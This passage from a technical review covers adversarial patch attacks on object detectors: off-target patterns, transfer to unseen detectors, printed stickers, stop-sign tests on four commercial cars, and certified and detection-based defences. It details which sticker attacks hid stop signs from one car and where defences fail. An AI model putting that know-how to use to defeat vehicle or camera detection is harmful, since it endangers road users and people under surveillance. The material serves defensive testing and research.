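To fill this gap for a particular system, an operator needs a few checks that Li and Shafto did not report. The most important is a random-noise control, since ordinary changes to an image can also alter detections. The operator should fill the same region as the attack with random pixels and count how often the target is lost, then repeat the test with a plain colour. Running the unaltered image through the full system again, including any compression, shows how often detections change without any alteration.

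Lian and colleagues included a noise control, and it makes a large difference to how their results look. The table gives mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, with the attack pattern optimised on the same detector:

| Detector | Original background (%) | Random noise (%) | Attack pattern (%) | Share of the drop that noise alone causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5x | 68.9 | 59.3 | 26.1 | 22% |
| YOLOv3 | 66.1 | 57.4 | 36.0 | 29% |
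| RetinaNet | 55.6 | 45.4 | 36.8 | 54% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 59.4 | 48.0 | 38.5 | 55% |

On RetinaNet and Cascade R-CNN, more than half of the damage came from losing the normal background, which requires no optimisation. *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* (2024) tested control patches on YOLOv7 to YOLOv10 and the transformer RT-DETR. Patches of random noise did almost no harm on a dataset of pedestrians but lowered mAP much more on COCO, and every model was sensitive to plain grey patches. A control run on one dataset therefore can't replace a control on another.

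Noise probably explains only a small part of Li and Shafto's targeted results. Even the 10-step attack could change pixels by large amounts, but their regression implies that it hid only about 1% of targets from Faster R-CNN, compared with 4% after 200 steps. If disturbing the pixels were enough, the extra steps should have made little difference. This is less certain for the untargeted attacks, where noise could account for a larger share of the results. On YOLOv3, the same calculation gives about 5% after 10 steps and 8% after 200. The control matters most for targets with a confidence just above the threshold, and the untargeted attacks also did best on these targets.

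A tester should also record what happens to the other objects in the image. If the attack hides the stop sign in 30% of images but hides a randomly chosen car just as often, it is disrupting the scene rather than singling out the sign. That may be just as dangerous, but it affects deniability differently. In one published example, an untargeted attack through a large chair made RetinaNet misplace several people and chairs at once. A success rate measured only on the target would not distinguish this attack from one that moved a single box.

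Reporting results at several confidence thresholds is useful because the choice of threshold can reverse the conclusion. Lian and colleagues rendered a car in a 3D simulation and surrounded it with their pattern. At a threshold of 0.25, YOLOv5s detected the car in 90% of images without the pattern and 80% with it. At 0.55, it detected the car in 84% of images without the pattern and only 25% with it. The attack therefore has little effect at the lower threshold but hides the car most of the time at the higher one. With the pattern, YOLOv3 missed the car every time at every threshold they tried, so the choice would not have mattered for that detector.

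A low success rate may also mean that the attack was weak. With the same limit on pixel changes and the same number of steps, the best earlier attack reduced the mAP of the transformer DINO to 7.3%, while the attack from Jayasundara and colleagues reduced it to 1.44%. Li and Shafto used only one algorithm, so their rates for RetinaNet and the two-stage detectors are best read as lower bounds on what an attacker with full access could achieve. A tester should try more than one attack and report the strongest result for each detector.

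Reports of an attack's success rate should also give the size of the altered region. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* describes an attack that enlarges its patch only when progress stalls, so the final patch size shows how much area each success required. For an off-object attack, a tester would also want to know how far the patch was from the object in each success.

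The images should come from the cameras the operator uses, or at least from similar scenes. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) trained YOLOv5s on 70,000 driving images and optimised a patch that covered 9.8% of the image, varying its position and scale at random. A similar design would suit a test of off-object attacks if the tester discards placements that touch the target.

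The number of images needed depends on how precise the estimate has to be. For a success rate p measured on n independent images, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). At a rate of 50%, 200 images give a margin of about 7 percentage points, and 4,000 give about 1.5. If two detectors each have a rate near 50% on separate sets of 200 images, a difference of less than about 10 points could easily be due to chance. Testing both on the same images, as Li and Shafto did, makes smaller differences easier to detect.

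Measuring a low success rate takes more images. If the true rate is 4%, a test with 200 images would produce about eight successes, too few to show much about which objects are at risk. Even if none of the 200 attacks succeeded, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%, which may not be low enough for a camera that records thousands of different scenes.

Repeating the whole randomised experiment would take a lot of computing time, since the original used the equivalent of 100 days on one data-centre graphics card. Half of that went on the version with the pixel limit, and much of the rest went on the shorter attacks. If computing time is proportional to the number of steps, the 200-step results without the limit took about 28 days. The missing checks would take much less time. A noise control needs only one pass through the detector per image, and anyone can rerun the detectors on the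 published images to count the other lost objects or try different thresholds.

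## Testing printed patterns, unknown detectors and real vehicles

Li and Shafto edited image files directly, had access to each detector's weights and made a new perturbation for every photograph. An attacker with a printed sticker may have none of these advantages. The sticker has to work in frame after frame as a car approaches, even though the printer and camera change its colours. It may also have to work on a detector the attacker has never seen. Li and Shafto did not test printed patterns or unknown detectors, so the evidence on these comes from other attacks, most of which differ from theirs in at least one important way.

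### Unknown detectors

Attacks made with TOG, the algorithm that Li and Shafto used, can work on detectors the attacker has never seen, but their success varies widely. In *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection*, Cai, Xie and colleagues (2022) made perturbations using Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 together and tested them on six other detectors. They tried to give one object in each photograph a particular wrong label, and counted an attempt as successful if the detector reported that label with an IoU above 0.3.

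The table shows success rates on 500 COCO photographs when the attack could change each pixel by up to 10 of the 255 brightness steps. The last two columns are for attacks that also change the labels of other objects, called helpers, or add false ones.

| Detector | Known to the attacker? | TOG (%) | Random helpers (%) | Helpers that fit the scene (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Yes | 29.0 | 40.2 | 41.2 |
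| YOLOv3 | Yes | 32.2 | 48.4 | 54.4 |
| RetinaNet | No | 7.4 | 11.2 | 12.0 |
| Libra R-CNN | No | 4.8 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| FoveaBox | No | 11.6 | 14.6 | 18.6 |
| FreeAnchor | No | 16.6 | 20.0 | 25.0 |
| DETR | No | 3.4 | 6.2 | 10.8 |
| Deformable DETR | No | 19.0 | 23.6 | 27.8 |

TOG succeeded about 31% of the time on the two known detectors and about 10% on the six unknown ones. The two transformers had the lowest and highest success rates of the six, so a detector's family is a poor predictor of its vulnerability. Tripling the limit on pixel changes roughly doubled the average success rate on unknown detectors, to 22%.

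Cai and colleagues chose helper labels that often appear alongside the false label. For example, to make a detector label a monitor as a sofa, they also made it report a potted plant. This raised the average success rate on unknown detectors from about 10% to 18%. Random helper labels raised it to 14%, so roughly half of the gain came from changing other objects, whether or not they fitted the scene. Some of the gain may also come from repeated attempts. The attack adds one helper label at a time, checks the result on the unknown detector up to six times and stops once it succeeds, while plain TOG seems to have been tried only once.

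These perturbations covered the whole image, including the target. An off-object attack may well transfer worse, because it depends on how a particular detector uses an object's surroundings. But hiding an object is usually easier than giving it a chosen label. If an off-object vanishing attack kept about a third of its success on an unknown detector, as TOG did here, the 32% for YOLOv3 with random pairs of objects would fall to about 11%. This is only a guess, since nobody seems to have measured it.

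An attacker who can submit images to the detector and see its scores does not have to rely on transfer. The 2026 attack in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* works this way and hid most objects from three detectors. It is unclear how many images the attack needs, because the paper gives the median for YOLOv5 as 49 in one table and 1,079 in another. The attack's search favours positions on or near objects, but its success rate on YOLOv5 was similar without that preference (78.9%) and with it (77.5%). This is mildly encouraging for an attacker who has to keep the patch off the target, although the patch could still land on the target when the preference was removed.

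The same attack makes a new patch for each image, so the attacker must be able to test the scene in advance. This is plausible for a fixed camera whose software the attacker can also run, but much less so for a passing car, because a bystander can't see the detector's scores and the camera's viewpoint changes with every frame.

### A printed patch that hides other objects

Lee and Kolter (2019) ran the main physical test of a patch that hides objects without overlapping them, in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*. They optimised a single patch against YOLOv3 for use on any image, randomly varying its position, size, angle and brightness. The patch covered about 4% to 8% of the image. The attack was untargeted because it raised the detector's loss on all the real objects in a scene.

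They first tested the patch digitally on COCO and compared it with DPatch, restricting both to colours that a real image can contain. These are the mAP figures at an IoU threshold of 0.5:

| Confidence threshold | No patch (%) | DPatch (%) | Lee and Kolter's patch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 55.4 | 39.6 | 13.8 |
| 0.1 | 50.3 | 34.7 | 10.4 |
| 0.5 | 40.9 | 26.8 | 7.2 |

The patch removed between 75% and 82% of the detector's mAP, depending on the threshold. In an easier test, where the patch stayed in the corner and could use any colours, it reduced mAP to 0.25% at the lowest threshold. Requiring the patch to use real colours and work in any position therefore weakened the attack even before printing.

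The digital figures don't show how many objects vanished. The patch could land on top of objects, and it attracted most of the detector's candidate boxes, so false boxes may account for part of the drop in mAP.

Lee and Kolter then printed the patch on ordinary paper and showed it to a webcam in natural light, with YOLOv3 running live. As long as the patch stayed still, YOLOv3 stopped detecting other objects, even moving ones. The patch's effect weakened with distance. A patch at the side of the view had to be larger to hide distant objects, and it failed to hide those that the detector was sufficiently confident about. These limits are hard to reconcile with the paper's opening claim that the patch can go anywhere in the image and make the detector miss everything.

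Lee and Kolter provide pictures and a video of their webcam test but no success rate. The test is good evidence that a printed pattern can hide objects it does not touch, but it shows almost nothing about how often this works. They also had the detector's weights and did not try to single out one object.

Pavlitska and colleagues later printed the patches they had designed to go under traffic lights and demonstrated them in a laboratory and at a test site.

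### What printing takes away

Printing can remove most of a patch's effect. Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, made patches for five objects, tested them digitally, then printed them on a professional machine costing about $35,000. The camera was half a metre away. This is how confident YOLOv3 was about each object:

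| Object | No patch | Digital patch | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Stop sign | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Bottle | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Cup | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Potted plant | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| Average | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.88 |

The digital patches lowered average confidence by 0.41 and the printed ones by only 0.08, so printing removed about 80% of the effect. At a confidence threshold of 0.3, the digital patches hid the cup and the plant, but the printed patches hid nothing. Printing similarly weakened a different attack on Faster R-CNN, whose average confidence was 0.98 without a patch, 0.77 with a digital patch and 0.93 with a printed one.

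Biton and colleagues probably placed their patches on the target objects themselves. They describe the patches as applied to the target object, and they varied the patch size to suit each object. A pattern on something else would normally have a weaker effect to begin with, so a smaller loss of effect would be enough to make it fail.

They suggest two causes. The first is colour, since a printer can't reproduce a digital pattern exactly. When they photographed the printed patches, 99% of the pixels differed from the digital version. The second is noise. In photographs of an unchanged scene taken 30 seconds apart, 78% of the pixels differed. Both percentages count a change of a single brightness step, so they overstate the differences. The largest change to any one pixel is more informative, averaging 221 of 255 steps between digital and printed patches, compared with 75 between repeated photographs.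 Colour therefore looks like the bigger problem.

The size of the gap also depends on the attack. Biton and colleagues used a software library's default settings and attacked YOLOv3 with DPatch, which Lee and Kolter had already found to be weak when limited to real colours. An attack designed for printing would probably lose less effectiveness.

The researchers also got around the gap by optimising the pattern in the real scene with a projector and a camera. With one of the camera's lenses, YOLOv3's confidence in a stop sign fell to 0, while a printed patch left it at 1.00. The projector shone directly on the sign from close range, so the attacker would find it hard to deny targeting it. Still, the result shows that the loss from printing is a practical obstacle that an attacker with enough access can overcome.

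### Patterns on the ground around a target

Several groups have tested printed patterns placed outside the target in aerial images, where the ground offers plenty of room for them. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reported one of the first real-world attacks of this type, using patterns that surround a car.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compared patterns on a car's roof with strips on the ground. They attacked a version of YOLOv3 trained on aerial photographs, which had an mAP of 56.22% without any patch. They also tried random patterns in the same positions. These are the digital results:

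| Position | Fall in objectness, attack (%) | Fall in objectness, random pattern (%) | mAP, attack (%) | mAP, random pattern (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 72.59 | 29.06 | 5.98 | 20.01 |
| Strips on three sides | 85.51 | 20.65 | 7.46 | 27.28 |
| Strips on two sides | 67.43 | 15.66 | 10.85 | 39.65 |

The strips on three sides reduced objectness more than the roof pattern did, even though they left the car untouched. Random strips on three sides caused about 59% of the total drop in mAP, so much of that drop came from putting any unfamiliar pattern next to the car. But the optimised strips reduced objectness about four times as much as the random ones, which is better evidence that the design mattered.

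After printing, the order reversed, and roof patterns lowered objectness more than ground strips did. A camera about 40 metres up filmed cars on a side street, and the researchers divided the average objectness with the pattern by the average without it. Roof patterns left between 20% and 34% of the original objectness, while ground strips left 43% for one car and 75% for another. If a car starts with an objectness of 0.95, the ground strips would lower it to 0.41 or 0.71, so a detector with a threshold of 0.3 would usually still find it.

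This comparison is weak because it includes only two measurements of the ground strips, both with a parked car in sunlight, and because one roof pattern in a car park also left 75% of the objectness. The table of printed results cites Du and colleagues, so the measurements may come from that earlier study rather than a new test.

Woo and Lee offer a plausible explanation for the reversal. A pattern on the roof stays in the same place relative to the car. The attack using strips on the ground depends on their position relative to the car, which can change with the viewpoint or a small error in placement. The same would apply to a bench and a stop sign.

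Surrounding the target completely works much better. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CBA*, printed patterns for scale models of aircraft. Some patterns were beside the aircraft, and others formed a background that followed its outline without covering it. The table gives detection scores from 0 to 1 for patterns made on YOLOv3 only:

| Detector tested | No pattern | Pattern beside the aircraft | Pattern all around it |
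|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.897 | 0.774 | 0.014 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.063 |
| RetinaNet | 0.988 | 0.883 | 0.000 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 0.999 | 0.924 | 0.318 |
| YOLOv5m | 0.904 | 0.801 | 0.643 |

This is the strongest evidence that a printed pattern can hide an object it does not cover, even from detectors the attacker did not use to make it. It is little help to attackers who want to hide their purpose, because an aircraft-shaped gap in the pattern shows which object it is for. Patterns beside the aircraft would be easier to explain away, but they barely worked.

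An attacker can also put the pattern on the camera. Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2021) put a translucent sticker on the lens to hide one class of object. According to *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, the detector missed 42.3% of stop signs in the physical test. The attacker doesn't have to alter any object in the scene but needs access to the camera, and people are unlikely to mistake a patterned sticker on a lens for street art.

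### Moving cameras

A patch that works in one photograph may fail when the camera moves. Researchers often estimate the effect of camera movement by digitally rotating and resizing a patch and pasting it into other images. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) checked that method against real photographs. They attached printed patches to seven target objects, including three road signs and a laptop, and took about 305 photographs of each scene from different positions. The model under attack was an image classifier.

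The printed patches succeeded in 45.26% of the photographs, close to the 51.72% that pasting predicted. But the prediction was far too high for photographs taken from less than a metre away and at an angle of at least 45 degrees, where pasting predicted a success rate of 59.85% and the real rate was 0.19%. The pasted version keeps too much of the pattern that a flat patch loses when seen from the side.

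Yuan and Zhang propose reconstructing the scene in 3D from photographs, attaching the patch to the object's surface and rendering the result from any position. This method predicted an attack success rate of 0.00% for the steep close-up views and 45.96% overall. It was less accurate beyond three metres, where it predicted 42% for views from nearly straight ahead, compared with a real rate of 25%. An operator who used it for a road scene might therefore overestimate the danger from distant patches.

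They also rendered patches in 59 scenes of everyday objects and 28 driving scenes, where the targets were traffic signs. The patches usually worked best near the view they were made for, and less well as the camera moved away. The tests used the detectors YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, which are closer to current practice than YOLOv3.

The gap in the image between an off-object pattern and its target also changes as the camera moves. Suppose a stop sign is 3 metres to the right of a car's path, and a bench is 4 metres to the right and 10 metres nearer to the car. If the camera's view is 90 degrees wide, their centres are about 3% of the image's width apart when the sign is 40 metres away, and about 12% apart when it is 20 metres away.

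A wider gap made every attack in Li and Shafto's experiments less likely to succeed. The bench also looks larger as the car approaches, which would offset some of this effect. Li and Shafto made a new perturbation for each photograph, so their results don't show whether one pattern could work throughout the approach.

### Tests on four commercial cars

A car may respond correctly to a sign even if its detector misses the sign in some frames. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested attacks on the sign recognition systems of four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. Earlier such studies had each tested at most one commercial model. The researchers list five possible models, made by Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai, but don't reveal which four they used.

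The researchers chose three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, because each had already hidden signs from unknown detectors in physical tests. None had public code, so the researchers rebuilt them with advice from their creators. They made each attack on YOLOv5 and on Faster R-CNN, which gave six sets of stickers per type of sign. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise 25 mph speed limit signs, with one car doing both. Pairing the six attacks with these five recognition functions gave 30 combinations.

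The researchers ran the tests on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. In each run, a researcher drove towards the sign at 5 mph from about 50 metres away. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver would need to react to it. They ran every combination three times, and all the cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

| Car | Sign | Combinations that worked |
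|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 0 of 6 |
| C2 | Stop | 2 of 6 |
| C2 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 |
| C3 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 |
| C4 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 |

Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two, RP2 made on Faster R-CNN and SIB made on YOLOv5, succeeded in all three, both against the stop sign function of the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% on unknown detectors in the original papers. FTE never worked, although its original paper reported success on a commercial car.

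These results are reassuring for most of the cars but worrying for C2. Two sets of stickers hid a stop sign from C2 every time, even though the attackers knew nothing about the inside of its system. In its original paper, RP2 succeeded on unknown detectors only 18.9% of the time, so readers of that paper would not have expected this result. An operator can't assume that a commercial system is safer than a research model.

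Three runs also leave a lot of uncertainty about each combination. An attack that works 60% of the time would fail three times in a row about 6% of the time. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts all the cars sold by five brands, one of which they did not test, and assumes that each brand uses the same system in every model.

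All the stickers were on the signs, so the study did not test patterns placed away from the target or whether a driver or investigator would have guessed the attacker's purpose. Stickers on the target should normally be the easier attack, so the many failures suggest that a sticker on a bench would often fail against most of these cars, though nobody has checked this.

### When one detection is enough

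Wang and colleagues think the low success rate may be partly due to what they call spatial memorisation. Once the car has detected a sign, it stores the sign and its location until it has driven past. An attack that hides the sign therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car could otherwise detect it.

To test for this, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove the car past where the sign had been. Three of the cars remembered the sign in every run, whereas ordinary object tracking typically keeps a lost object for no more than about three seconds.

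Suppose a car has ten independent chances to detect a stop sign and remembers any sign it detects. An attack that hides the sign with a probability of 90% each time has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of hiding it throughout the approach. An attack that creates a false sign needs to succeed only once, so with a 10% chance each time, the probability that the car will remember a false sign is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

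Wang and colleagues turn this into a general formula. They divide the approach into n stretches and measure fᵢ, the share of frames in stretch i in which the attack hides the sign. The estimated chance of hiding it throughout is:

S = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(m/n), where m = d / (v × t)

Here d is the distance at which the car can first detect the sign, v is its speed, and t is the shortest time it needs to memorise a sign. The number of chances, m, is larger when the car is slow or memorises quickly.

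The three attacks were measured outdoors with printed stickers at up to 30 metres, and the formula was averaged over a range of speeds and memorisation times. The unknown detectors were six research models, including YOLOv8 and DETR.

| Attack | Frames hidden, known detector (%) | Whole approach, known detector (%) | Frames hidden, unknown detectors (%) | Whole approach, unknown detectors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
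| RP2 | 56.8 | 6.6 | 42.6 | 14.5 |
| SIB | 87.1 | 45.1 | 38.9 | 12.4 |
| FTE | 47.5 | 5.2 | 35.7 | 11.0 |

An attack can fail against a car with this kind of memory if it works poorly at just one range of distances. RP2 hid the sign from the detector it was designed against in every frame between 25 and 30 metres, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. A study that reported only the average of 56.8% would make the attack look far more dangerous to such a car than it is.

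The formula's result depends heavily on t, which is uncertain. The experiment showed that one second is enough for three of the cars, but they may need much less. For example, if a car travelling at 30 mph can detect a sign from 30 metres, and an attack hides the sign in 90% of frames throughout the approach, the formula gives a success rate of 79% when t is one second but less than 1% when t is 0.05 seconds.

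The formula also treats the chances as independent, which they probably aren't. Successive frames look similar, so an attack that works in one will probably work in the next. In the example with ten chances, the true success rate would probably be between 35% and 90%.

The tests on the cars only weakly support memorisation as the main explanation. Every attack failed on C1, the only car that did not remember signs, while C2, which did remember them, was the only car on which any attack worked. The detectors must account for some of the differences between cars. The low speed may also have mattered, because it gave the cars far more time to detect the sign than they would have on a real road. Covering 50 metres takes about 22 seconds at 5 mph but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph.

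Mislabelling is harder to predict. Wang and colleagues did not test it, but they point out that its effect depends on whether the car replaces the label in memory with a later one. If the car keeps the first label, the attack has to work when the car first recognises the sign. If a later label replaces it, an attack on a speed limit sign has to work just before the car passes.

Suppose an attack hides an intruder from a security camera in 90% of frames, and the result in each frame is independent of the others. If a single detection triggers the alarm, the intruder has about a 65% chance of setting it off within ten frames. If the software requires detections in at least five of the ten frames to avoid false alarms, the chance falls to about 0.2%. An operator therefore needs to know how the system combines frames to interpret a success rate for single images.

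None of these studies tested a commercial vehicle, surveillance camera or drone with a pattern placed on one object to conceal that the attacker's target was another. The patterned umbrella that draws in a tracking drone is not such a test, because the drone is following the person who holds it. To test this directly, researchers would put a printed pattern on an object other than the target, drive a car past at normal speed and record whether the car failed to detect the target. They would then repeat the run with an ordinary picture in the same place.

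## Choosing and checking defences

Researchers usually test patch defences with the patch on the object they want the detector to miss. In an intent-obfuscating attack the pattern is on something else, such as a bench near a stop sign, so the published results may not apply to these attacks. The main exception is ObjectSeeker, from Xiang and colleagues. They measured its protection separately for patches on the object, near it and far from it, and proved that the protection holds for any pattern within stated limits.

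### Masking half of the image

ObjectSeeker works with an existing detector and needs no retraining. If the software covers the adversarial pattern before running the detector, the pattern can't affect the result. The software does not know where the pattern is, so it tries many masks:

1. It places 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines at equal intervals across the image. Each line divides the image into two parts, and the software blanks out each part in turn, which gives 120 masked images.
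2. It runs the detector on the original image and on all the masked ones.
3. It discards a box from a masked image if more than 60% of that box lies inside a box with the same label from the original image, because the two probably show the same object.
4. It merges the remaining masked boxes that cover the same object.
5. It reports the merged boxes together with the boxes from the original image.

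Without an attack, the third step removes most of the extra boxes, so the output is close to the detector's normal output. If a pattern on a bench hides a stop sign, the detector draws no box for the sign in the original image, so any "stop sign" boxes from the masked images stay in the output.

This approach suits intent-obfuscating attacks because two upright rectangles that do not overlap must be separated horizontally or vertically, so a vertical or horizontal line fits between them. Blanking out the bench's side of a line between the bench's box and the sign's box removes every altered pixel and leaves the whole sign. Li and Shafto used bounding boxes to check for overlap, so such a line exists for every pair of objects in their experiments. When the pattern is on the sign itself, any mask that removes the pattern also removes part of the sign.

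### What the proof guarantees

Xiang and colleagues call a patch "far" if it is more than 10% of the image's height and width away from the object. An "over" patch has pixels inside the object's box, and a "close" patch is anywhere in between. For each annotated object in a test set, their certification program tries every allowed position of the patch. At each position, it applies each mask that covers the whole patch and checks whether the detector finds the object in at least one of the resulting images. The attacker has no influence over those images, so the result is the same for every pattern on the patch.

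The attacker still controls what the detector reports on the original image, and could create a box there that makes the third step discard the good one. But the attacker's box would need the right label and would have to cover more than 60% of the good box, so it would usually cover part of the object too. The share of the object that the reported box covers is always greater than:

(0.6 × M − O) / G

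M is the area of the good box, O is the area of the box outside the object, and G is the area of the object. Suppose a stop sign measures 100 by 100 pixels, and the detector finds it on a masked image with a box of the same size shifted 30 pixels to the side. The guaranteed share is (6,000 − 3,000) / 10,000, or 30%. In the main results, an object counts as certified if this share is above zero.

The table gives certified recall for a square patch covering 1% of the image. YOLOR is a one-stage detector, and Swin is a two-stage detector with a transformer backbone. Without an attack, the detectors found 80% of the objects in PASCAL VOC and KITTI and 60% of those in COCO.

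| Dataset and detector | Far (%) | Close (%) | Over (%) | Change in mAP without an attack (points) | DetectorGuard, far (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, YOLOR | 58.9 | 46.7 | 18.0 | −1.4 | 32.7 |
| VOC, Swin | 68.0 | 55.2 | 22.5 | −1.3 | 31.2 |
| COCO, YOLOR | 41.5 | 28.8 | 15.5 | −1.0 | 13.7 |
| COCO, Swin | 34.9 | 24.8 | 11.7 | −0.7 | 11.4 |
| KITTI, YOLOR | 82.3 | 48.9 | 10.3 | −0.3 | 24.2 |
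| KITTI, Swin | 68.8 | 43.7 | 10.5 | −0.1 | 23.9 |

Certified recall is about three to eight times higher for far patches than for patches on the object. An attacker who moves the pattern off the target for deniability therefore makes the attack much easier to defend against. An object without a certificate is not necessarily vulnerable, because the attacker still has to find a pattern that works.

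DetectorGuard is an earlier certified defence from 2021. It uses a separate image classifier to look for objects and raises an alert if it finds one that the detector's boxes do not account for. It roughly doubles the running time, far less than ObjectSeeker adds, but it certifies fewer objects and does not protect their labels. With YOLOR, it raised a false alert on 5.2% of clean VOC images.

ObjectSeeker's guarantee only partly covers mislabelling. A certified object always gets a box with the right label, so an attack can't replace "stop sign" with "umbrella". However, ObjectSeeker also keeps every box from the original image, so the output may list both a stop sign and an umbrella in the same place. That may be enough for a car that stops for any stop sign, but the output wouldn't show which of two conflicting speed limits is real, and a program that counts objects would count one too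 many.

### Where ObjectSeeker falls short

The lines are in fixed positions, so there may not be one between the pattern and the target. With 30 lines, the spacing is about 3.2% of the image, and any wider gap always contains a line. Li and Shafto's most successful squares were 1% from the target, and a gap of that size contains a line only about 31% of the time. When it doesn't, a mask that removes the whole pattern can also cut up to 2.2% of the image's width or height off the target, which could remove a small, distant sign completely. An operator can add lines, though this takes more computing, and the operator of a fixed camera could place them between important objects and whatever stands next to them.

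The confidence threshold may be a bigger problem. To limit false boxes, Xiang and colleagues discarded masked boxes with a confidence below 0.8 for YOLOR on VOC and below 0.7 on COCO. The targets in Li and Shafto's easiest pairs had confidences below 0.5. Few such targets would reach 0.7 or 0.8 with part of the scene masked, so ObjectSeeker probably gives the least protection to the objects that are easiest to attack. A lower threshold would certify more objects but also let through more false boxes.

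Masking removes context that the detector may need, as well as the pattern. This probably affects small objects most, since larger objects had higher certified recall. About 47% of the objects in COCO cover less than 1% of the image, compared with about 10% in VOC. This may be one reason the COCO results are worse.

The certificates also cover much smaller patterns than those used in the most successful attacks. Xiang and colleagues tested patches covering up to 10% of the image and found that certified recall for far and close patches barely changed. Li and Shafto's two largest squares covered 25% and 49% of the image. A line still separates patterns this large from the target, but it may leave only a narrow strip of the image around the target. The certification code is public, so an operator could measure the effect on certified recall.

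One line may not be enough if the attacker alters two objects, for example one on either side of the sign. Xiang and colleagues tried pairs of masks against two patches that each covered 0.5% of the image. On 200 VOC images, certified recall was 51.7% for far patches and 24.6% for close ones. They checked only one in 2,500 of the possible pairs of positions, so these figures are estimates rather than full certificates.

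The guarantee gives little information about where the object is. A "stop sign" box that covers the whole image would satisfy it, which may be acceptable for detecting a sign but not for steering a robot around obstacles. A variant of ObjectSeeker guarantees an IoU above 0.5 when the patch is far from the object. With YOLOR, it certified 48.3% of objects on VOC and 37.8% on COCO.

Speed depends mainly on the number of masks. With 10 lines in each direction, ObjectSeeker took about 771 milliseconds per image on one graphics card and 117 on eight. Halving the image's width and height cut this to about 40 milliseconds, or 25 images per second, and certified recall fell only from 58.8% to 58.4%. Ten lines are enough for far patches because the lines are 9.1% apart, less than the 10% gap that defines a far patch, but they would miss many narrower gaps.

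Certified defences have improved since 2022, but mainly for image classifiers. *CertMask* (2025) reduces the computation needed for certification, but leaves patches of unknown size to future work. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends certification to images that the classifier gets wrong. *MRCert* (2026) is about certifying images after deployment, when they may already contain a patch. None of these methods certifies a detector's boxes. *LipSSD* (2026), a paper on making detectors more robust, describes certified defences for detection as "still at an early stage". ObjectSeeker still seems to be the best option for an operator who wants a proof.

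### Finding and removing the pattern

Many defences try to find and erase the patch before the detector runs. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared nine of these defences, along with DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. They used 13 attacks and 11 detectors to make 94 types of patch, then added the patches to photographs from COCO and a pedestrian dataset to produce 94,000 images.

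The table shows average precision for detecting people. The average without a defence was 30.7%. The last column gives the lowest score for any combination of detector and attack.

| Defence | How it finds the patch | Average (%) | Lowest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | Generative model | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | Segmentation | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | Patch detector | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| LGS | Abrupt changes between pixels | 71.6 | 29.6 |
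| Ad-YOLO | Patch detector | 63.1 | 26.6 |
| SAC | Segmentation | 60.9 | 20.6 |
| Jedi | Areas with unusually high entropy | 58.9 | 19.0 |
| Zmask | Unusually strong activity inside the network | 56.7 | 6.4 |
| DIFFender | Generative model | 56.2 | 12.0 |

NutNet did best overall and took 71 milliseconds per image, while PAD took about 30 seconds. Zheng and colleagues also printed 30 patches and photographed them at different distances, angles and light levels, collecting 540 frames. Defences that did well on digital images generally did well on these frames too. PAD was the exception, because it often misclassified people as patches and erased them.

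The benchmark does not show how well these defences would protect a stop sign from a pattern on a bench, because Zheng and colleagues describe patch attacks as placing a pattern on an object and report no tests with patches elsewhere. In principle, a patch away from the target should be easier to deal with, because erasing it leaves the target intact. But Li and Shafto altered everything inside the perturbed object's box, so erasing the altered area would also remove the bench, and a robot could then drive into it.

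Patterns that look like ordinary pictures are also harder for defences to find. The natural-looking patches from *Diffusion to Confusion* left average precision at 71.2% without a defence. SAC raised this by only 0.2 points and NAPGuard by 2.8, although PAD raised it by 13.4. These patches were much weaker attacks even without a defence, so an attacker who wants a patch to look natural may have to accept a lower success rate. Attackers can also design a pattern to fool both the detector and the defence, which worked well against SAC but much less well against PAD.

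In a separate test with one patch and YOLOv3, average precision was 87.4% with NutNet and 69.2% with ObjectSeeker. This difference doesn't justify choosing NutNet over ObjectSeeker for off-object attacks. The patches were placed where ObjectSeeker is weakest, and NutNet's score was measured against particular attacks and is not a proven guarantee.

### Checking that objects fit the scene

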